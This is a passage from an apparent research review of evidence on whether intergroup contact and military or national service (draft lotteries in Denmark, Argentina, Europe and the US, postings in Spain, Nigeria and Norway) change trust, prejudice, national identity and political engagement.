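In Iraq, behaviour towards other players improved while most attitudes towards Muslims stayed the same, but a study in Lebanon found that attitudes improved and behaviour did not. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) placed Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week programme of psychological and social support. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice than those from separate classes but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture.

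The drop came mainly from the Lebanese, the dominant group. Mousa and colleagues see signs that some Lebanese participants felt their status was under threat or had bad experiences in class. Fatigue is another possible cause, since participants had just spent 12 weeks with the other group and may not have wanted to spend another evening together. Lessons in empathy modestly reduced prejudice without this side effect.

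The two newest reviews disagree on whether behaviour is generally harder to change than attitudes. Lowe found smaller effects on observed behaviour and choices involving real money than on survey answers, while Clochard found slightly larger ones. Either way, the warm feelings former participants express in surveys are a poor guide to what they will do, and evaluations of national service often rely on such surveys.

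### From acquaintances to strangers

The oversight argument depends on people extending what they learn about a teammate or colleague to people they have never met. Pettigrew and Tropp thought that people typically do this. Lowe tested it by comparing different outcomes within the same experiments, and found that effects on attitudes and behaviour towards a whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people participants had met. That gap is larger than the average effect of contact, which is only about 0.1 SD. Clochard found only a slight difference, and a clearly positive effect on views of the whole group. Lowe's method is better for this question, but few experiments measured both kinds of outcome, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

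Some caution about strangers is reasonable, because one pleasant teammate is weak evidence about millions of people. People may also treat a new friend as an exception among their group. If so, meeting many members of a group should change beliefs more than getting to know one well. Lowe and three colleagues tested this by having Hindu men work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who worked with one person formed stronger personal ties, but only those who met several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how the men behaved towards Muslims in general.

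A lasting improvement in attitudes toward one group may not increase social trust, which is trust in people generally. A Christian who stops fearing Muslims may still think that most people would cheat him if they could. The meta-analyses measure prejudice and relations between particular groups, so their averages provide little evidence about social trust. Mousa came closer to measuring it by asking the Iraqi players whether they would trust a Muslim to receive a cash transfer on their behalf, and having had Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to their answers.

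The cricket leagues produced a more hopeful result that did not depend on mixing castes. Lowe had the men play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Men who had played on single-caste teams sent more than men who had not played in the leagues, whatever their partner's caste. Shared activity may therefore build some trust even among people who are alike. If so, losing a workplace could reduce trust even if everyone there had the same background. But the Nigerian classes are a reason not to rely on this, because bonding there mostly benefited the men's own group.

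### From trust to political action

Trust contributes to oversight only when people act on it. The main results of the three field experiments concern prizes, friendships, trade and gifts of money. They do not show whether participants became more likely to vote in elections, sign petitions or complain about officials.

Trust may make people more willing to join a campaign, but Aghion and his co-authors found that it also tends to go with less demand for regulation. Contact with powerful people could even weaken oversight. A worker who gets on well with executives may come to expect fair treatment and see less reason to demand inspections.

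Contact might also affect politics without changing trust, for instance by giving people friends who vote. Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues found that some Spanish conscripts whom a lottery had sent away from their home regions voted at higher rates in national elections decades later, but the finding does not show that trust was the reason.

Even if contact raises trust, a rough calculation suggests that few of the people it reaches may go on to act. Suppose a programme reaches all 10,000 adults in a town and raises the share who trust strangers from 50% to 54%. This is a generous assumption because it treats Lowe's 0.08 SD as an effect on social trust. The town gains 400 trusting people. If trust makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to join a campaign for better oversight, the campaign gains 40 members. Forty active members could sustain a residents' association, but the programme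 had to reach 250 people for each of them, so recruiting 40 people directly would be much cheaper.

A programme in Nigeria took a more direct approach by having farmers and herders, who had been in violent conflict, make public decisions together. As Lowe recounts, Grady and colleagues (2023) randomly chose ten communities to take part for 18 months and five as a comparison. In the ten, mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, residents discussed the causes of the conflict at public forums, and community leaders received help with mediation. Afterwards, people in these communities had better attitudes towards the other group and felt safer, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets.

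Most residents had not taken part, so the improvement apparently spread beyond the people who met. Most contact experiments, like draft-lottery studies, compare individuals and would miss much of that effect, so their small average effects may understate what contact can do. But the study covered only 15 communities and the program combined many elements, so nobody can tell whether the contact, the mediation or the boreholes caused the improvement.

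## What do draft lotteries show about military service?

Draft lotteries provide little evidence that military service makes people more trusting. Years after lotteries in Denmark and Argentina, men who had been called up trusted other people about as much as men who had not, although neither survey was large enough to rule out a modest effect. Service made Danish men more interested in politics, and it made Argentine men more attached to their country but also more sympathetic to military coups. In Europe, the last men liable for conscription had slightly less confidence in parliament and a less favorable view of immigrants than the first men who were not liable.

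Governments have often expected military service to do more than this. In *A School for the Nation?*, Krebs identifies three ways an army might unite a country. It might teach recruits shared values, bring them into contact with one another, or change the country's future leaders. Comparing men who were called up with men who weren't tests the first two fairly well, but provides little evidence about the effect on leaders.

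### Denmark, fifteen years later

Denmark has used a lottery to choose conscripts since 1849. Men take a medical examination and an intelligence test shortly after turning 18, and those who pass, about 55% in the years around 2000, draw a number. The military later sets a cut-off and calls up everyone below it. In 2015, Jakobsen and Serritzlew interviewed 1,101 men by telephone from the draw held in the first half of 2000, which called up roughly half the participants. They left all questions about conscription to the end so that the subject would not affect the other answers.

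The conscripts served about nine months on average. Most lived in barracks, often far from home, with men from other regions and classes. This is close to the experience that supporters of national service have in mind, yet being called up had no detectable effect on social trust, attachment to Denmark or willingness to make sacrifices for society. Institutional trust was slightly lower among the men called up, but the difference could be due to chance.

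The clearest effect was on political interest, which rose by 0.17 SD. The increase remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten outcomes, and was nearly as large as the gap in political interest between men whose parents both had higher education and other men. Jakobsen and Serritzlew suggest that being compelled to serve may make a man curious about the political system that compels him. Another possible cause is the classroom teaching in military training. The results for party choice fit the first explanation, since the men called up were more likely to support the Liberal Alliance, which wants service to be voluntary, and less likely to support the Danish People's Party, which strongly favours conscription. But these shifts were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of parties.

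Danish service also seems to have made men less deferential to authority, if it had any effect. Men who were called up placed 0.18 SD less importance on teaching children obedience, though this result narrowly missed significance after correction. They were also less likely to say that society works best with significant rules to prevent disorder (61%, compared with 69% of men who were not called up).

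More interest and less deference could both help collective oversight, perhaps more than trust would. But the survey measured how interested men said they were, and a man can follow politics without joining a campaign or complaining to an official. Some evidence on behaviour comes from France, where Fize and Louis-Sidois (2020) found that military service increased voter turnout.

### What the Danish survey could have missed

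Jakobsen and Serritzlew designed their survey to detect an effect of being called up of at least 0.15 SD. Of the men called up, 69.5% served, and 21.6% of those not called up served as volunteers. The draw therefore changed whether a man served in only 47.9% of cases, so the smallest effect of serving that the survey could detect is about 0.31 SD (0.15 divided by 0.479). That is about 16 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

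Once a survey is complete, a 95% confidence interval is more useful than a detection limit, which describes what the survey could be expected to find before anyone answered it. The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The published article shows these intervals only in charts, but its other numbers are enough to estimate them. An effect of 0.17 SD with a p-value of 0.004 implies a margin of about 0.12 SD on either side, and the margins for the other outcomes should be similar. The table treats the social trust estimate, which was very close to zero, as exactly zero.

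| Outcome in Denmark | Plausible effect of being called up (SD) | Plausible effect of serving (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust | −0.12 to +0.12 | −0.25 to +0.25 |
| Institutional trust | −0.21 to +0.03 | −0.44 to +0.06 |
| Political interest | +0.05 to +0.29 | +0.11 to +0.60 |

The intervals are slightly narrower than the detection limit suggests, but serving could still have raised or lowered social trust by more than a conventionally small effect without the survey detecting it. The results for institutional trust almost rule out a useful gain in confidence in the state, but they are compatible with a substantial loss.

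In Lowe's review of registered experiments, contact between groups improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. If military service had an effect of that size on social trust, a survey with Danish rates of compliance would need about 21,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only 8,226 men took part in the half-yearly draw, so researchers would have to combine several draws. The Danish null result is therefore good evidence that nine months in barracks does not greatly change how men see strangers, but it is hardly any evidence against an effect as small as that of contact in general.

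### National pride in Argentina

Argentina conscripted men until 1994 and broadcast its draft lottery live on national radio and television. Each year the lottery assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to every three-digit ending of a national identity number, and men with high numbers had to serve, usually for a year. In *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023) surveyed 3,086 men born between 1944 and 1975, nearly all of them at least 28 years after their draw. About 12% of the men with low numbers had served, and drawing a high number raised that share by 39 percentage points. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro mainly estimate the effect of serving.

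Service raised an index of national values by 0.23 standard deviations. The index combines pride in being Argentine with agreement that Argentina is the best country to have been born in, despite its problems. Former conscripts also felt similar to about 7 more in every 100 of their compatriots, and were less likely to object to neighbours from certain groups, such as indigenous people.

Service also made men's close confidants a more varied group, by 0.31 SD, though it did not increase their number. Among men whose parents had not finished high school, those who served were 17 percentage points more likely to have a college graduate with whom they would discuss personal problems. Many supporters of national service hope it will create lasting friendships across class lines, and this is the best evidence that a year in the army can do so.

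These effects did not extend to the civic values index, which covered voting, disapproval of tax evasion and disapproval of taking the law into one's own hands. The estimated effect on the index was 0.02 SD. Voting had little room to rise, since 93% of the men spared service voted regularly in a country where voting is compulsory for most adults. The other two measures had plenty of room to rise, but service made no detectable difference to either.

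Social trust did not change detectably either. In Argentina, serving raised the share of men who trust others by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a margin of about 10 points either way. Averaging this with the Danish result, with more weight on the Argentine one because it is more precise, suggests an effect on social trust between −0.13 and +0.18 standard deviations. This average is rough because it treats two very different armies as the same, but it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

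Ronconi and Ramos-Toro also asked the former conscripts whom they had met. The effect on national values was much larger among men who had served outside their home province, and somewhat larger among those who remembered more varied comrades. But it was still about 0.2 SD among men who had stayed in their own province, and clear among those who remembered less variety than average. Contact therefore seems to have strengthened the effect without being its main cause. The evidence from memory is weaker than the evidence on provinces, because a man's pride in his service may affect how he remembers the mix of people he served with. Random postings in Spain and Nigeria test the effect of contact more directly.

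The more likely cause is what conscripts were taught. They saluted the flag daily, marched in parades and swore allegiance. When the researchers asked all the men what values conscription had passed on, those who had served were 10 percentage points more likely to mention comradeship or other kinds of social integration. Only about 9% of the men with low lottery numbers mentioned anything resembling civic values, and service had no detectable effect on that share. There is little sign that the Argentine army tried to teach recruits how to question a budget or use a court, and an army that did might get different results.

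### Conscripts and the governments they served

If service works by teaching, its effects should depend on who runs the army. The Argentine lottery can test this because it continued through military rule and the return to democracy in 1983. Service lowered the civic values index by an estimated 0.19 SD before the return to democracy and raised it by an estimated 0.27 SD afterwards. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

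The men also seem to have absorbed their governments' economic views. Raúl Alfonsín, president from 1983 to 1989, believed in state intervention, and men who served in those years became about 21 percentage points more likely to agree that the government should regulate the economy. Those who served under his free-market successor, Carlos Menem, became 84 points less likely to agree. A fall is believable, but not one that large, since only 52% of the men spared by the lottery agreed. The estimate is very imprecise because the lottery caused few men in these age groups to serve, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to one of more than 100.

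Another survey based on the same lottery had more alarming results. *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,133 men born between 1958 and 1976 and found that conscription produced a lasting "military mindset". Former conscripts were more likely to support coups against civilian governments, to justify using violence to settle conflicts, and to want compulsory service for others. They also scored as more authoritarian and less tolerant on standard personality scales. Many of them had served under the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, which would fit the idea that recruits adopt the outlook of those in charge.

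Only 6% of the men invited to that survey answered it. The draw apparently did not affect who took part. Ertola Navajas and colleagues found that 48.7% of respondents had numbers that made them liable to serve, compared with 47.7% of all men in the same age groups. The comparison between called-up and spared men is therefore probably fair, but the men who answered may not resemble Argentines in general.

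More support for coups is one of the most direct harms to collective oversight that a survey could find, since a coup removes the elections and courts through which people correct their rulers. It also makes national service a riskier way to protect democracy, because a government that sets up a service programme to teach civic skills cannot control what a later government will teach with it. In Europe, men seem to adopt their government's outlook less readily, which is somewhat reassuring, but this is partly because armies have a culture of their own.

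### What happened when European countries stopped conscripting

Most European countries ended conscription in the two decades after the Cold War, so researchers can compare men born just early enough to be drafted with men born just too late. Suppose a country stops calling up men born from 1985 onwards. Men born in 1984 and 1985 grew up in nearly the same circumstances, so a sudden jump in trust between the two birth years probably comes from the end of conscription. Researchers fit a line to survey answers about trust on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity.

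*Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, by Bove, Di Leo and Giani, uses survey data from 15 countries to compare men born on either side of the cut-off for conscription. It leaves out university graduates, who could often postpone service, and its main estimate covers about 12,500 men born within seven years of the cut-off. Men who had just escaped conscription trusted parliament, parties, politicians and the legal system more than men who had just been liable for it. The difference was 0.026.

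Jakobsen and Serritzlew misread this figure as 0.026 standard deviations. Bove and colleagues measured trust on an index from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.026 is 2.6% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible trust. Indices of this kind usually have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25, so the effect is probably between 0.10 and 0.13 standard deviations, four or five times the size Jakobsen and Serritzlew give. For trust in parliament alone, the effect was 6.5% of the average score. If that average were 4.2 out of 10, the gain would be a little over a quarter of a point.

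On this reading, the European and Danish results are fairly consistent. The Danish survey's best estimate of conscription's effect on institutional trust was about −0.09 SD, but the survey was too small to confirm an effect of that size. Conscription probably lowers confidence in the state slightly, but that doesn't necessarily harm oversight.

The comparison with women, who were never conscripted, cannot quite rule out the possibility that something other than conscription raised trust in both sexes. The estimate for women was only 0.008, but the difference between men and women was 0.018, with a margin of about 0.021 either way, so the true difference could be zero.

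Bove and colleagues think that conscripts absorb a military culture that places the armed forces above civilian politics. They find that opinions about institutions were more uniform among men liable for conscription, which supports this explanation, but the result was only weakly significant. They find no sign that schooling or views of the current government explain the effect. Resentment still could, since a man who lost a year to the army when his younger brother did not have to serve might trust politicians less, regardless of what the army taught him.

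### Warmer to compatriots, colder to immigrants

A stronger national identity can make people less welcoming to outsiders. *Serving Countries, Shaping Views* (De Luca, Montalbano and Stillman, 2025) compared men who had been liable for conscription with men who escaped it because it had ended, across 21 European countries. Among men without degrees, those who escaped service viewed immigrants more favourably by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, and women of the same ages showed no such change. Men who had been liable were also about four percentage points more likely to feel strongly attached to their country.

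The main estimates use men born within 15 years of the cut-off. The effect shrinks and becomes uncertain when the researchers keep only men born close to it, who are the most comparable. De Luca and colleagues attribute this to long phase-outs, during which many men who were still liable on paper never served, and the effect grows when they exclude those men. However, a similar jump also appears when they set the end of conscription as much as four years too early. Phase-outs could explain that too, but so could a gradual change in young men's attitudes unrelated to the army. The result is plausible, but the effect would be small even if the estimate were correct.

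The effect was stronger among men who had served under left-wing governments, which doesn't fit well with the idea that conscripts adopt their government's outlook. De Luca and colleagues suggest that armies teach patriotism whoever is in office, and that this teaching has more effect when civilian leaders are saying something different. The two findings can both be right. Argentina's change of regime in 1983 also changed the army, where Alfonsín reformed the code of military justice, while a change of government in an established democracy may leave officers and training largely unchanged.

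In a working paper on the European reforms, Weiss (2022) found that supporters of different parties were less hostile to each other in cohorts exposed to conscription. Together with the Argentine finding on friendships, this suggests that service can improve relations among fellow citizens. Service might help less where oversight depends on cooperation with people abroad or on the participation of recent immigrants.

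### The Vietnam draft

The United States used lotteries based on dates of birth to call men up for the Vietnam War. The draws of 1969 to 1971 led to call-ups, but they affected whether men served in a smaller share of cases than the Danish or Argentine draws did, because many men had already enlisted, obtained deferments or failed to qualify. This makes the effect of serving hard to estimate. If being called up had an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD), the implied effect of serving would be about 0.10 SD in Denmark, where the draw determined service for nearly half the men, and about 0.7 SD among American immigrants, where it did so for only 7%. Any chance error grows by the same factor.

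*The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024) studied white men using national surveys from 1978 to 2021. For those born between 1950 and 1952, being called up raised the chance of serving by 17 percentage points. It also made their views of Black Americans, and of policies to help them, more favourable by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (SD) across 20 measures. If this came entirely from military service, the effect of serving was about 0.43 SD, far larger than the average effect of contact between groups in experiments.

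The best reason to believe the result comes from the 1972 lottery, in which the government drew numbers for men born in 1953 but never called any of them up. These men's racial attitudes did not depend on their numbers, so a bad number alone apparently did not change their views. The result may therefore come from living and working with Black soldiers.

There are also good reasons to doubt the change in racial attitudes. Green and Hyman-Metzger planned to test 28 sets of outcomes, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for that many. They ran the same analysis on women, whom the draft could not have affected, and found an apparent effect more than half as large as the men's, though it was not statistically significant. The lottery had no detectable effect on party loyalty or voting, so even if the men's racial attitudes did change, there is no sign that they used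 their main political power, the vote, any differently.

Any effect seems to have faded. The estimates imply a difference of 0.18 SD in 1978 that shrank steadily and would have disappeared by about 2010. Other draft studies show a similar pattern. Erikson and Stoker (2011) followed 260 men first interviewed in high school and found that those with a high risk of being drafted were more liberal in 1973 but not clearly so in later interviews. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2019) surveyed 912 men more than four decades after the lotteries and found no appreciable effect on political trust, party loyalty or views on foreign policy.

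The draft did not detectably help immigrants to integrate. Zhang and Lee (2025), in *Military Service and Immigrants' Integration*, examined about 28,500 men who had moved to the United States before 1969 and appeared in the 2000 census. Those who had served in the Vietnam era were nearly 8 percentage points more likely to be citizens than similar men who hadn't. They also spoke better English and more often had American-born wives. When the researchers compared men by their lottery numbers, these advantages all disappeared. Immigrants who already felt at home in America had probably been more willing to serve. The same kind of selection bias makes it hard to interpret the high voting rates of former service-year members.

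Because so few men served as a result of the draw, the estimates of the effect of serving are very imprecise. The estimated effect on citizenship ranges from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 8. Zhang and Lee can therefore show that the simple comparison is misleading, but not that service had no effect. Mazumder (2017) found that service in the First World War did make immigrants more likely to become citizens and to marry Americans. The army may integrate newcomers only when the public honours them for joining, and Vietnam veterans came home from an unpopular war that their country had lost.

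### Why the lotteries disagree

The Argentine and Danish results conflict less than they appear to. Service increased national values in Argentina and had no detectable effect on national attachment in Denmark, but the Danish survey had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as Argentina's. The effects may also differ, since the Danish estimate was slightly negative, but the surveys are too small to show whether they do.

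The kind of state that runs the army probably explains more. Danish conscripts served a stable democracy and became, if anything, less authoritarian, whereas many Argentine conscripts served a dictatorship and became more authoritarian. Earlier lottery studies also found that conscription made men more likely to commit crimes in Argentina and less likely to in Denmark. Two countries are not enough to establish that the regime was responsible, since they also differ in wealth, how their armies treat recruits and what jobs are available afterwards. The change within Argentina after 1983 is better evidence because it holds most of those differences constant.

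War matters too, even for conscripts who never fight. Argentina fought guerrillas at home in 1975 and 1976 and lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Among the age groups that served in those years, service lowered civic values by 0.40 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on national values. Only about 6% of the conscripts serving in 1982 went to the Falklands, so combat can hardly be the main reason. Perhaps these men learned to distrust a state that was losing a war or turning its army on its own citizens. European governments now bringing back conscription because of Russia should not assume that results from peacetime will hold if a war begins.

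Time since service is a weaker explanation. The effect on American racial attitudes faded over three decades, but Argentine men who had served still held stronger national values after about as long, and the European effect on views of immigrants was larger among older men. The Argentine effect may have lasted partly because the men kept talking about what they had learned. Those who had served were 17 percentage points more likely to talk at least occasionally about the values the army had taught, and a belief that people keep repeating may last longer than one that depends on comrades they no longer see.

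Researchers also use similar words for different outcomes. Ertola Navajas and colleagues found that Argentine conscripts became less tolerant on a general personality scale, while Ronconi and Ramos-Toro used a question about indigenous neighbours and found conscripts more willing to live beside people unlike themselves. These two measures can produce different results, and a man can like his neighbours while believing that the army should sometimes overrule their votes. Collective oversight depends on both tolerance of other people and respect for their votes, so a study that measures only one of them can make service look better or worse than it is.

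Lottery studies compare men of the same age who drew different numbers in a society where conscription continues. Reform studies examine the end of conscription, which changes the rules for everyone and also changes what the men who avoid service expect of the state. Reforms are therefore closer to a government's choice about whether to introduce service for a whole generation, but their effects are harder to separate from other changes at the time. Results from both methods point towards slightly lower institutional trust, and this agreement gives the finding some weight. Studies of the Danish and Argentine lotteries found no effect on social trust, the outcome most important to the case for national service. Green and Hyman-Metzger also planned to test trust in people, and report weak effects on a range of outcomes unrelated to race. All three lotteries applied only to men.

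## Does it matter where and with whom people serve?

Where people serve can affect how they see their country for decades. Spanish conscripts from regions with separatist movements felt more Spanish if a lottery had sent them to another part of the country. Nigerian graduates who served outside their own ethnic region were several times more likely to be living outside it seven years later. But people's feelings about other groups mostly changed little, and one clear change in Norway disappeared within six months. In Turkey, conscripts sent by lottery into a civil conflict became more hostile to minorities.

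### Testing contact and testing service

Studies of draft lotteries measure the combined effect of everything service involves. A conscript lives with strangers, but he also takes orders, salutes a flag and loses a year of pay. If living with strangers made conscripts more trusting and resentment made them less so, a study might show no overall effect.

Researchers can better isolate the effect of contact by comparing people who all served but were assigned by chance to different places or rooms. Everyone in such a study follows orders and gives up a year, so any later difference between the groups should come from where they served or whom they served with.

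Comparing people who served near home with people who served far away cannot show whether service is better than no service. Suppose 50% of men who never served trust others, compared with 46% of those who served near home and 49% of those who served far away. A study of postings would find that serving far away raised trust by 3 percentage points. If the country sent half its conscripts to each kind of posting, a study of its draft lottery would find that service lowered trust by 2.5 points. Both findings would be correct, but the first would help a government that already has conscription decide where to send people, while the second would help a government decide whether to introduce it.

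A distant posting also changes where a conscript lives, as well as whom he serves with. In an unfamiliar town far from his family, he may grow fond of the place without making a friend there. Studies that randomly assign rooms within one camp avoid this problem, because everyone lives in the same place.

### Spanish conscripts far from home

Spain used to decide where conscripts served by public lottery. For most of the period, each province held its own draw, so two men from the same town could be sent to opposite ends of the country. Bagues and Roth (2022), in *Interregional Contact and the Formation of a Shared Identity*, surveyed 3,231 men who had taken part in these draws up to 1991, on average about 37 years earlier. Two-thirds had been assigned outside their home region, and about 97% served where they were assigned.

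The draw changed whom the men met. About 35% of a man's fellow conscripts came from his own region if he served there, compared with only 5% if he served elsewhere. Because even the men who stayed served with many outsiders, the study compares men who had a lot of contact with outsiders to men who had even more. It may understate the effect of contact on people who would otherwise have had none.

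Decades later, men felt warmer towards people from the region where they had served, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 SD. Bagues and Roth also asked the men how many lost wallets people in different cities would return. They guessed about 0.03 SD higher for the region where they had served. The survey could detect such small effects because each man rated people from all over Spain, so the researchers could compare his rating of one region with his ratings of the others.

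There was little sign that this warmth extended to Spaniards in general. When asked to divide 100 euros between a random Spaniard and someone from their own province, men who had served away from home did not give detectably more to the random Spaniard. They also did not think people from other regions were more honest. This fits experiments on contact, in which people often warm more to those they have met than to everyone else.

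National identity changed more, but only among men from the Basque Country, Navarre, Catalonia, Galicia and the Balearic Islands, where many people feel more attached to their region than to Spain. For these men, serving elsewhere raised an index of identification with Spain by 0.22 SD, about a quarter of the gap between their regions and the rest of the country. They also felt warmer towards other regions in general, by 0.23 SD. Among men from the rest of Spain, the effect on identity was close to zero.

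The men seem to have gained some affection for Spain without becoming less attached to their own regions. One question required a choice between region and country, while two others covered only pride in being Spanish and feelings about the flag. Answers to all three moved by broadly similar amounts.

There are two reasons for caution. Bagues and Roth had not planned to divide the regions this way before collecting the data, although the result holds under several other definitions of a nationalist region. Their survey also began with questions about military service, which may have influenced the later answers.

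Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues found a similar effect in different data, government surveys from 2013 to 2017 that included 679 men from the last years of the lottery. Among men from Catalonia, the Basque Country, Navarre and Galicia, a posting elsewhere raised the share who felt at least as Spanish as regional by about 11 percentage points, from a base of about 61%. That is roughly 0.22 SD, the same as Bagues and Roth's estimate. The true effect may have been larger, because the researchers inferred each man's posting from his birthday and province of birth, and errors in that step tend to shrink the estimate. The sample is small, with only about 170 men from the four regions, but women with the same birthdays showed no clear difference, which is some evidence that the lottery was the cause.

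### Did the Spanish postings change how men voted?

The two studies differ on party choice. Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues found that men from the four regions were 11 percentage points less likely to vote for a regionalist party if they had served elsewhere. Bagues and Roth, who studied nearly five times as many men, found little effect on voting for such parties. They also found no appreciable change in left-right political views or in views on redistribution between regions or a Catalan independence referendum.

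The studies agree more closely on turnout. Bagues and Roth found a large increase in voting among men whose family background predicted weak attachment to Spain, and Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues found a rise of about 11 points in the four regions. This is the Spanish result most relevant to collective oversight, because people who don't vote give up their simplest means of correcting a government. The effect is still uncertain, because the 11-point estimate is only marginally distinguishable from chance, and Bagues and Roth examined many outcomes, some of which would show an apparent effect by luck.

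The effect of a stronger national identity on democratic oversight is harder to judge. It could make a Catalan more willing to join a national campaign. But regionalist parties also scrutinise the central government, which would not necessarily become more accountable if they lost votes.

### Spanish men whom the lottery exempted

The Spanish lottery also offers a rare chance to compare the effect of contact with the effect of service itself. In some years, mainly in the mid-1980s, the army could not take every eligible man, so the draw exempted some from service. Bagues and Roth surveyed 387 of the exempted men. The table gives their estimates for men from the five nationalist regions, with approximate 95% margins of error.

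| Comparison | Difference in identification with Spain (SD) | Margin of error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Served elsewhere, compared with served in home region | +0.22 | ±0.2 |
| Served elsewhere, compared with exempted | +0.20 | ±0.3 |
| Served in home region, compared with exempted | −0.06 | ±0.3 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that military service increased these men's identification with Spain only when they served away from home. The average effect of conscription would then depend on the share of men the army sent away. If it sent two-thirds of them, service would raise identification with Spain by about 0.11 SD on average.

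The margins of error are too wide to be confident about this, because few of the exempted men came from these regions. The pattern is plausible, though, and resembles the Argentine finding that service strengthened national values most among men who left their home province. Among men from the rest of Spain, service raised identification by about 0.1 standard deviations wherever they served, but that could also be chance.

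### Nigeria's youth corps

Nigeria runs a civilian version of the same experiment. It set up the National Youth Service Corps in 1973, three years after a civil war, to send new graduates to live and work for a year in states other than their own. *Does Exposure to Other Ethnic Regions Promote National Integration?* (Okunogbe, 2024) follows up Yoruba graduates of one university seven years after their service. The Yoruba are one of the country's largest ethnic groups and live mainly in the southwest. Some of the graduates had served in majority-Yoruba states, but most had served elsewhere.

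The main analysis covers 582 people and leaves out 62 others who admitted influencing their posting. Only about 11% of the 582 had originally drawn a Yoruba state, so the results depend on a comparison group of about 60 people. Because some graduates later changed their posting, Okunogbe used the original draw to estimate the effect of actually serving elsewhere, as researchers do with draft lotteries.

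Those who had served outside the Yoruba region were five times more likely to live outside it. In the wider sample of 644, which includes people who influenced their posting, Okunogbe estimated that serving elsewhere raised the share living outside the region from about 4% to about 19%. Even so, about four in five of those who served elsewhere still lived in Yoruba states. Most of the increase came from people who had settled in a state other than the one where they served, so the year seems to have made people more open to living in other parts of the country generally, not just where they had served.

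Service elsewhere also taught people about the rest of Nigeria. Okunogbe asked them to name the governors and capitals of various states. For states outside the Yoruba region, the share of correct answers rose from 39% to about 53%, and people knew more even about regions where they had not served. This knowledge is a small part of civic capacity, but a more practical gain than most studies of service have found.

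Pride in being Nigerian rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the wider sample, and pride in being Yoruba by about 0.28. Being an outsider for a year may remind people where they come from. Okunogbe concludes that national and ethnic identity can thrive together, which matches the Spanish evidence that men gained national loyalty without losing their regional loyalty.

The graduates did not become friendlier towards other ethnic groups. An index of how close they felt to these groups, how much they trusted them and whether they would accept a member as an in-law hardly changed (an estimated −0.04 SD, with a margin of about 0.23 either way). People can evidently move across the country, learn about it and take pride in it without trusting its other ethnic groups any more than before.

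Accounts of this study differ because there are two versions of it. Okunogbe's 2018 working paper reported that people who had served elsewhere were four times as likely to live outside their ethnic region, and more likely to have only Yoruba among their closest friends. The summary of the published article changes "four times" to "five times", omits the finding on friends, and adds that participants had more romantic relationships across ethnic lines. The two versions are easy to confuse because the World Bank now shows the newer summary on its page for the 2018 paper. The finding on romance is also uncertain, since the share of the wider sample who had ever dated a non-Yoruba rose by only 6 percentage points, which could be chance, and there was no clear increase in mixed marriages.

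Sending people to unfamiliar places can also be dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that corps members have died in post-election violence, in sectarian fighting and through medical negligence. It still judges that the corps has promoted unity to some extent. In *Does inter-group contacts reduce ethnic-based political polarisation?*, Omoju plans to study the separate question of whether the postings make Nigerian politics less ethnic.

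### Mixed rooms in the Norwegian army

Norwegian researchers tested contact more directly by randomly assigning army recruits to rooms for eight weeks of basic training. Recruits in the same camp had the same officers and routine, so only their roommates differed. Roommates had a great deal of contact because they usually trained as a team, worked 10 to 15 hours a day and could not sleep outside the base. They held the same rank and pursued common tasks under one authority, which meets Allport's conditions about as well as any real setting could.

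Finseraas and Kotsadam (2017), in *Does personal contact with ethnic minorities affect anti-immigrant sentiments?*, surveyed about 530 recruits of Norwegian background from the 2014 intake before and after training. Those who had shared a room with someone of non-Western background rated immigrants' work ethic about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who had not. But they were no more likely to support equal welfare rights for immigrants or to think that immigration made Norway a better place to live.

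The researchers had expected a better opinion of immigrants' work ethic to increase support for equal rights, but it did not. Contact seems to have corrected recruits' beliefs about immigrants without changing their views on policy. A recruit can see that his roommate works hard and still think newcomers should receive less from the state.

In a simple comparison, recruits who had more minority friends at school were more favourable to immigrants on all three questions. That suggests a much greater effect, but selection bias could explain it.

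The next year's intake played a trust game like the one in the Indian cricket leagues. In *Trust, Ethnic Diversity, and Personal Contact*, Finseraas, Hanson and colleagues (2019) gave each soldier 100 kroner, about 12 dollars, to keep or send to a stranger. Half the soldiers heard that the stranger was called Ali, and half heard Morten, a typical Norwegian name. Soldiers who had shared a room with someone from a minority sent Ali about 10 kroner more than other soldiers did, a difference of 0.27 SD.

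This is one of the few results from any service study to suggest that trust can spread from a roommate to a stranger, which the argument about oversight depends on. But the result is fragile. Only 51 soldiers with a minority roommate played with Ali, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers could not establish that the effect was larger for Ali than for Morten. They also had no time to register an analysis plan, because the army confirmed their slot only days before. The stakes were low, since only one soldier per session received the money.

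### Attitudes that faded within six months

Neither study of mixed rooms followed the recruits after basic training, but a Norwegian experiment on gender did. Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth randomly placed women in some squads and compared the men in those squads with men in all-male ones. After eight weeks of living and working with women, men were 14 percentage points more likely to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones. They also became more supportive of gender equality in general.

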